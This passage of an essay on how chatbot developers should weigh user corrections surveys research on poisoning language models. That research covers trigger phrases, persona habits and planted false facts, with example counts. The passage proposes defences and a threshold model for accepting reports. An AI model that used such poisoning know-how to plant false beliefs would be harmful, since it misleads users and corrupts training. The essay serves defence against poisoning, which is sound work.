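where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind but stays at 3% if those examples are unrelated.

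Corrections could work in a similar way. Suppose the packaging maker's false reports all mention its brand, and thousands of honest reports have the same format. A model trained on the false reports alone might seem unaffected, while one trained on all the reports might learn to call the D2 test optional whenever the brand comes up. This is speculative, because the experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, and taught habits and personas more than facts. The effect also depends on a distinguishing feature, since it disappeared in all nine settings tested when the researchers removed the names from the lists.

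The number of false examples an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do:

| Change in the model | False material used |
|---|---|
| Chooses false news over the truth 73% of the time | 100 ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones (Hillel and colleagues) |
| Produces gibberish after a trigger phrase | 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) |
| Answers one named user in German | About 500 lists, with 100,000 clean ones (Clarke and colleagues) |
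| Favours a false capital in direct comparisons | 1,000 statements (Tian and Rizoiu) |
| Begins to treat a false claim as true in open answers | 2,000–10,000 documents (Slocum and colleagues) |
| States a falsehood in 16% of open answers | 5,000 ratings among 5,000 ordinary ones (Hillel and colleagues) |

### Defences

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can contribute. If the developer counted at most five ratings per account on any subject, the packaging maker would need 40 accounts to place 200. Requiring a verified phone number would make those accounts more expensive, but a determined group can recruit real people, as with coordinated rating on Community Notes. The limit wouldn't affect Berg's supporters, since 200 of them could send one rating each. It would be better to limit each claim as well, for instance by training on at most 20 examples that support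 the same unverified statement, however many people sent them. Twenty is below every amount in the table, although nobody has shown that it is safe. The developer would also need software that recognises the same claim in different wordings.

A developer can also discard ratings of answers that repeat the user's claims. Hillel and colleagues' attack depends on getting the model to give such answers, and software could detect them with little effort by checking whether the claim in a rated answer first appeared in the user's message. If the packaging engineer explains the D2 rule, the chatbot agrees and the engineer presses thumbs up, the rating adds nothing to the engineer's written correction. An attacker could avoid the filter by hinting at the claim, but getting the model to produce the right falsehood hundreds of times would then take much more work.

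Requiring independent evidence is the strongest of these defences because it works whatever the sender's motive. A rating contains no evidence, so it should never change a model's belief by itself, though a cluster of ratings can help the developer decide what to check. Berg's supporters would fail the requirement because the official result contradicts them. The mistaken engineer could cite a real regulation, so the checker would also have to look for a corrigendum. The packaging maker could set up websites to publish its own evidence, but for simulant D2 this shouldn't matter if the checker goes to the EU's Official Journal, since thousands of pages elsewhere can't change the Journal's text.

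Many claims can't be checked against an official record. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states, so that chatbots can exclude those sites from their sources. Such a list would have stopped Mistral's model from relying on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, but it would miss new sites until someone identifies them.

Waiting a month before accepting a correction based on a recent page helps the developer guard against false claims on new sites. In that time, the hosting provider may take the page down or someone may publish a rebuttal. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page collected by successive automated web crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. But waiting doesn't stop a patient attacker, and falsehoods can survive for years when nobody looks at them, as Wikipedia's Jar'Edo Wens hoax did.

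The regression tests before each release should include factual questions that the developer has kept out of training, especially about any claim that has attracted an unusual number of reports. The tester should ask both open and multiple-choice questions, and should repeat them. If a model states a falsehood in 16% of its answers, asking once will probably miss it, but asking ten times gives an 83% chance of seeing it. The tests should also include tasks that use the fact indirectly, like Tian and Rizoiu's game, and compare the model with a version that had the same training without the new corrections. The main weakness of these tests is that someone has to know what to ask. Reports and ratings provide a list of suspect claims, but false pages can enter the training data from the web without anyone submitting a report or rating.

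Besides looking for accounts that act together, auditors can check whether many reports cite sites with the same owner. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned data looked harmless alone, so auditors should test a suspicious batch by comparing a model trained on the full mixture with one trained on everything except that batch. This is expensive for a large model, and a small one may react differently. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, though they have not tested this. A developer could put all corrections into one format before training and still keep the dates and labels that helped Gracia's models, as long as honest and suspicious entries both have them.

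If poisoned data gets through anyway, training the model on the truth may not fully repair the damage. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training without the false statements, the number of prompts on which the model began its answer with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In another experiment, they trained poisoned models on the true capitals until the models preferred the right one in at least 96% of direct comparisons. In the guessing game, however, these models led the program to the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had the same corrective training without being poisoned first reached 88.4%. When the original false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the corrected models got 82.7% of games right. These results come from a few runs of one model, but they suggest that rolling back to weights saved before the poisoning is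 safer than training over it. To roll back, the developer has to know which update introduced the false statements.

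## How much evidence a correction should need

Defences against false corrections also delay true ones. If a developer waits a month to see whether anyone rebuts a correction, users keep getting the old answer for that month. The developer therefore needs a rule for how sure it must be before accepting a correction.

### The acceptance threshold

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may or may not have a disease and the treatment has side effects. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the standard rule for that decision, and it carries over to corrections. Let $p$ be the probability that a correction is right, $B$ the harm the developer avoids by accepting a right one, and $H$ the harm it does by accepting a wrong one. Accepting is better on average when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, which means

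$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Each harm is the daily harm multiplied by the number of days until someone fixes it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot says that the simulant D2 test is mandatory, and someone reports that it is optional. If the report is right, manufacturers are paying for a needless test. The harm is 1 unit a day and will continue for 200 days if the developer does nothing, so $B$ is 200. If the report is wrong and the developer accepts it, some manufacturers skip a safety test, and the harm is 5 units a day.

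| How long a false correction lasts | $H$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50 | 0.20 |
| 40 days | 200 | 0.50 |
| 200 days | 1,000 | 0.83 |

A report with a 60% chance of being right is worth accepting if the developer would undo a mistake within 10 days, but not if the mistake would last 200 days. The developer might therefore add the report to a store of corrections, where entries can be deleted, and wait for better evidence before using it in training.

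The 10 days must include the time it takes someone to notice the mistake, which is usually the longer part. The figure must also be an average, because a few mistakes last far longer than the rest. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which only 1% of Wikipedia hoaxes went undetected for more than a year, but the longer a hoax survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. If 99 out of 100 false corrections last one day and the other lasts 1,000, the average is about 11 days.

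The threshold also depends on the direction of the correction. Suppose the packaging engineer instead reports that the chatbot calls the test optional when it is mandatory. Then $B$ is 5 units a day for 200 days, or 1,000, and a false correction does 1 unit of harm a day. Even if the false correction lasted 200 days, the threshold would be 0.17. A packaging maker that wanted the chatbot to call the test optional would have to meet a threshold of 0.83.

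### How attackers lower the odds

To estimate $p$, the developer can combine the share of corrections that are right with the results of a check, using Bayes' rule:

$$p = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)w}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of submitted corrections that are right, $r$ is the share of right ones that pass the check, and $w$ is the share of wrong ones that pass.

When most contributors are honest, $\pi$ can be high. On Stack Overflow, the figures from Shanto and colleagues imply that reviewers rejected only about 4% of suggested edits for introducing something incorrect or harmful, though reviewers will have missed some. But attackers change both $\pi$ and $w$. In another invented example, a developer gets 100 honest corrections, 80 of them right, and its check passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

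| What people submit | Right ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | $p$ after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honest corrections | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| The same, plus 100 false ones chosen at random | 72 | 24 | 75% |
| The same, plus 100 false ones chosen to pass | 72 | 74 | 49% |

In the last row, the attackers choose falsehoods that already have some support on the web, such as the wording of a regulation before its corrigendum, and the check passes 70% of them. The check is as good as before, but passing it is now only weak evidence that a correction is true. The developer should measure $w$ on the corrections it receives, and again whenever a subject starts to attract an unusual number of reports.

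Attackers can also try again. If a false correction has an independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Grok, for example, has accepted a reworded request after rejecting a similar one. The developer should count all the attempts at one claim together.

A contributor's record helps a developer judge only some submissions. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions on Grokipedia, while more than half of the contributors had made only one. A developer could learn a lot from the records of those 13 people, but most other contributors have almost no record to check.

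Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tested a rule for accepting users' corrections in a chatbot. The software stored each of the model's answers with a confidence from 0 to 1. It accepted a correction if that confidence was below 0.75 or if a document in its own collection supported the correction. With a very small model, the rule accepted 44% of true corrections to stored answers and 15% of false ones. If half of the corrections were true, about 75% of the accepted ones would be true, which is above the 0.20 threshold but below the 0.83 threshold.

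Cochinescu acknowledges that anyone could overwrite an answer the model was unsure of, even when the document collection contradicted the correction. The confidence scores were also poor. Scores based on word probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Scores based on how often the model's answers agreed when it was asked repeatedly did so 66% of the time. But a model gives a learned error consistently, so a rule based on confidence would keep the wrong answer about simulant D2 in place unless the software could find the corrigendum.

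### When another check is worth the delay

The developer can also put off the decision and look for more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two cut-offs for this choice in medicine, based on the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should leave the patient untreated below the lower cut-off, treat at once above the higher one, and run a test in between.

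A specialist might take five days to check the earlier report that the D2 test is optional, and might approve 90% of right corrections and 10% of wrong ones. The wait would reduce the benefit of a right correction from 200 units to 195. If a false correction would last 200 days and $p$ is 0.8, then on average accepting the report unchecked loses 40 units, rejecting it gains nothing, and checking it gains about 120.

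| How long a false correction lasts | Reject without a check | Check | Accept without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $p$ below 3% | 3–65% | Above 65% |
| 200 days | Below 36% | 36–97% | Above 97% |

For a mistake that lasts 10 days, the threshold for accepting a report unchecked rises from 20% to 65%. The 20% threshold was based on the assumption that the only alternative was to leave a possible error in place for 200 days, but the specialist can settle most cases in five days.

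These cut-offs don't account for the specialist's time. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) reports that 4,506 people proposed 13,116 edits in Grokipedia's first four weeks. Checking them all, at half an hour each, would have taken about 40 people working full-time. The number of people who ask a question multiplies $B$ and $H$ equally, so it doesn't change the acceptance threshold, but it does affect whether a check is worth the specialist's time. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) reports that the median Wikipedia hoax had three views a day, while 1% of hoaxes had at least 100. Half an hour spent checking one of those widely read hoaxes could protect over thirty times as many readers as half an hour spent on the median one.

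A developer won't know the right cut-offs at the start, but it can adjust them. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a system that sorts a model's answers into accept, reject and uncertain. It runs an expensive check on every uncertain answer and on a random sample of the others, then adjusts the cut-offs to bring the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections towards chosen targets. If a developer used this method for corrections, the random checks on rejected reports would be especially useful, because without them it wouldn't find out that it had rejected a true correction.

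Shanto and colleagues suggest reducing the work of review by accepting safe-looking edits automatically after a waiting period unless a reviewer steps in. This would suit a correction to a museum's opening hours. For simulant D2, it would amount to accepting the report unchecked, since few reviewers would happen to look at it.

### Harms that don't share a unit

The formula requires $B$ and $H$ to be in the same unit, but many harms have no common unit. A developer can count the cost of needless laboratory tests in euros, but it can't easily compare that cost with an illness or with what Holmen suffered when ChatGPT called him a murderer.

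Kalai and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They propose telling a model how confident it must be before it answers, and scoring its answers accordingly. If the required confidence is $t$, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so a mistake loses 3 points when $t$ is 75%. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

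It is often easier to start from a threshold and work out what it implies about the relative harm of the two errors. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that doctors who treat everyone with at least a 5% risk of a disease are assuming that leaving it untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. A developer that insists on 95% certainty is assuming that a false correction does 19 times as much harm as missing a true one. That may be reasonable for a correction about a medicine, but it is hard to defend for one about the name of Elmsted's mayor. Setting a threshold for each of a few broad classes of risk would probably work better than calculating one for every correction.

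People also weigh the same harms differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. In the D2 example, doubling the weight on $H$ would raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.33 for a mistake that lasts 10 days, and from 0.83 to 0.91 for one that lasts 200. A patient bears both kinds of harm, so it makes sense to let the patient choose the weight. With a chatbot, the developer chooses the weight, but the manufacturer saves the money and its customers eat the food. An outside body should at least be able to see which weights the developer uses.

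Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same consideration in both the probability $p$ and the harm $H$. A developer that has already lowered $p$ because many reports about vaccines are false shouldn't also raise $H$ for that reason. $H$ should reflect only what would happen if this particular report were false.

### Saying that a fact is disputed

The model could also describe both positions, as a Wikipedia article does. Suppose this does 0.4 units of harm a day whichever side is right, because readers have to work out for themselves which side to believe, and that all the harms in the D2 example last 200 days. Keeping the old answer is then best when $p$ is below 40%, replacing it is best above 92%, and describing both positions is best in between.

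An attacker could exploit the "disputed" label. A packaging maker that can't reach 83% might reach 40%, and a chatbot that calls a mandatory safety test "disputed" gives manufacturers an excuse to skip it. The label should therefore require separate evidence that reliable sources still disagree after considering each other's evidence. A thousand reports wouldn't be enough, and neither would a regulation and its corrigendum, because the second document replaces the first.

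How a model words a corrected fact matters too. Cochinescu's software says "I believe" when it states any fact it learned from a user, rather than presenting the fact as its own knowledge, but it doesn't mention that a user supplied it. Readers often miss such subtle signals, as the crowdworkers missed chatbots' indirect objections to false statements. A sentence such as "The regulation as first published made this test optional, but a later corrigendum made it mandatory" is clearer and gives the reader something to look up.

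Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train a model to answer or abstain according to a confidence level stated in the prompt. In an earlier attempt that the paper cites, the model did not learn to adjust its behavior to the level. So developers should test whether their model follows an instruction to answer only when it is 90% sure.

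### Four systems compared

Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, Community Notes and Grokipedia don't calculate thresholds, but their rules have a similar effect.

| | Wikipedia | Stack Overflow edits | Community Notes | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Almost anyone, by editing the page | Anyone | Contributors who have earned the right, and AI writers | Readers and Grok |
| Who decides | Other editors, through reverts and discussion | Usually two reviewers who agree; experienced users can skip review | A formula that looks for support from opposed raters | Grok |
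| Evidence required | A reliable published source | None; reviewers use their judgment | None that the formula counts, though raters can open the links | None; sources are optional |
| Speed | Immediate, but disputes can take weeks | When two reviewers have agreed | Hours for a typical successful note; most never get a verdict | Minutes at first, then five months without decisions |
| Known weakness | Errors that nobody checks or that sources share | Reviewers may lack the expertise to spot a subtle error | Hides true notes that one side rejects | Inconsistent rulings and an unreliable log |
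| Appeal | Talk page, then a request for comment; no final authority on content | A new suggestion, or a complaint on the discussion site | More ratings, until the status locks after two weeks | Another request to Grok |

$H$ is small on a busy Wikipedia page because any reader can undo a mistake, but much larger on a page that nobody watches. A wrong note on X also discredits the post's author, which raises $H$ and gives X a reason to be stricter.

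Grokipedia's speed would suit a site where mistakes are easy to reverse. But DiResta and Robertson point out that during the halt, people with unreliable biographies could not even appeal to the AI. A working appeals process reverses false corrections sooner, so a developer can accept corrections on less evidence. A developer that wants to accept corrections quickly should therefore spend money on appeals as well as on the first check.

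### Matching checkers to claims

Each of the four kinds of claim needs a different checker.

| Kind of claim | First checker | What to look for | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with a public record | A volunteer, or a model that opens the source | The official text and anything that has replaced it | A specialist in the subject |
| Fact that changes | Software that compares answers with official pages | A dated record, with a date for the next check | A member of staff |
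| Contested claim | A panel whose members usually disagree, with specialists to check sources | Whether the answer describes the main positions fairly | An independent editorial board |
| Fact about a private person | Staff who keep the evidence confidential | Any source for the claim, and proof that it concerns this person | An independent reviewer |

A change of office-holder is an easy case. The blogger Camestros Felapton reports in *Slopopedia lurches back* (2026) that when Grokipedia started updating again in the autumn of 2026, it stopped describing Andy Burnham as mayor of Greater Manchester and named him as the UK's prime minister. Software could have found the change on the government's website the day it happened, without anyone voting on it or weighing the records of the people who reported it, and an entry in a store of corrections would have fixed the answer at once. Camestros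 Felapton adds that less prominent pages still had many errors. In a town like Elmsted, the official page may be months out of date, so the software should send a user's report to a member of staff when the page shows no recent update.

A volunteer checking a drug dose may not notice that the product's leaflet applies only to adults, or to a different strength of tablet, even though the dose looks like a stable fact with a public record because a regulator has approved the leaflet. Suppose a report says that the chatbot's maximum dose is too low. If the report is wrong, accepting it could do 1,000 units of harm on the first day, before anyone has time to undo the change. If it is right, keeping the old answer for the five days a pharmacist needs to check it does 50 units of harm. The report should then be accepted unchecked only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. A quick rollback would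 hardly lower that threshold, because deleting the entry doesn't help someone who has already taken an overdose.

The routing therefore has to depend on danger as well as the kind of claim. Corrections to doses should go straight to a pharmacist, who should check the current leaflet for the right country. A second pharmacist should repeat the check without seeing the first one's verdict. Until they finish, the chatbot can decline to give a dose and send the user to the leaflet or a pharmacist.

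Even when a historical event is contested, as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima is, some reports concern stable facts. If someone reports that the chatbot has the date wrong, a volunteer can settle it in a minute. But if someone reports that the chatbot is wrong to call the bombing necessary to make Japan surrender, $p$ has no clear meaning, because historians disagree. The developer can replace that claim with a narrower, checkable one, such as that the answer leaves out a view many historians hold. Specialists can confirm the omission, and the panel can judge whether the revised answer treats each view fairly. The panel's members would have to disagree about this subject in particular, and American Democrats and Republicans may disagree about it less than American and Japanese readers do.

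Letting an AI choose its own sources when it judges a correction would be risky. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 85.5% of Grokipedia's entries on controversial topics cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable, and 21.7% cited one they have blacklisted. Musk, who founded Grokipedia because he considered Wikipedia biased, would dispute those ratings. That is a reason to have people with opposing views agree on the list of sources before the AI uses it.

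The last case is a private person's record. Suppose a chatbot says that a teacher was convicted of fraud, and the teacher replies that the conviction belongs to someone else with the same name. Withdrawing accusations that have no source would not help, because a court record does show a fraud conviction under that name.

Grokipedia made this kind of mistake about Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) describes an article that merged him with a baseball coach of the same name and said the coach managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later won a Pulitzer Prize. The coach died in 2002 and Adair now teaches at Duke University, so a checker could have used public facts to tell the two men apart. Adair counted 32 errors in a second article, which was about the right Adair, but thought Grok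 had made up only seven of them.

The teacher has no such public biography, so staff would have to compare a date of birth or an address with the court record, and keep those details private. The chatbot should leave out the conviction while they check. Leaving it out stops serious harm immediately if the teacher is telling the truth, and staff can restore the statement in a few days if not. A real fraudster could make the same claim, so the omission should expire unless the evidence arrives by a set date.
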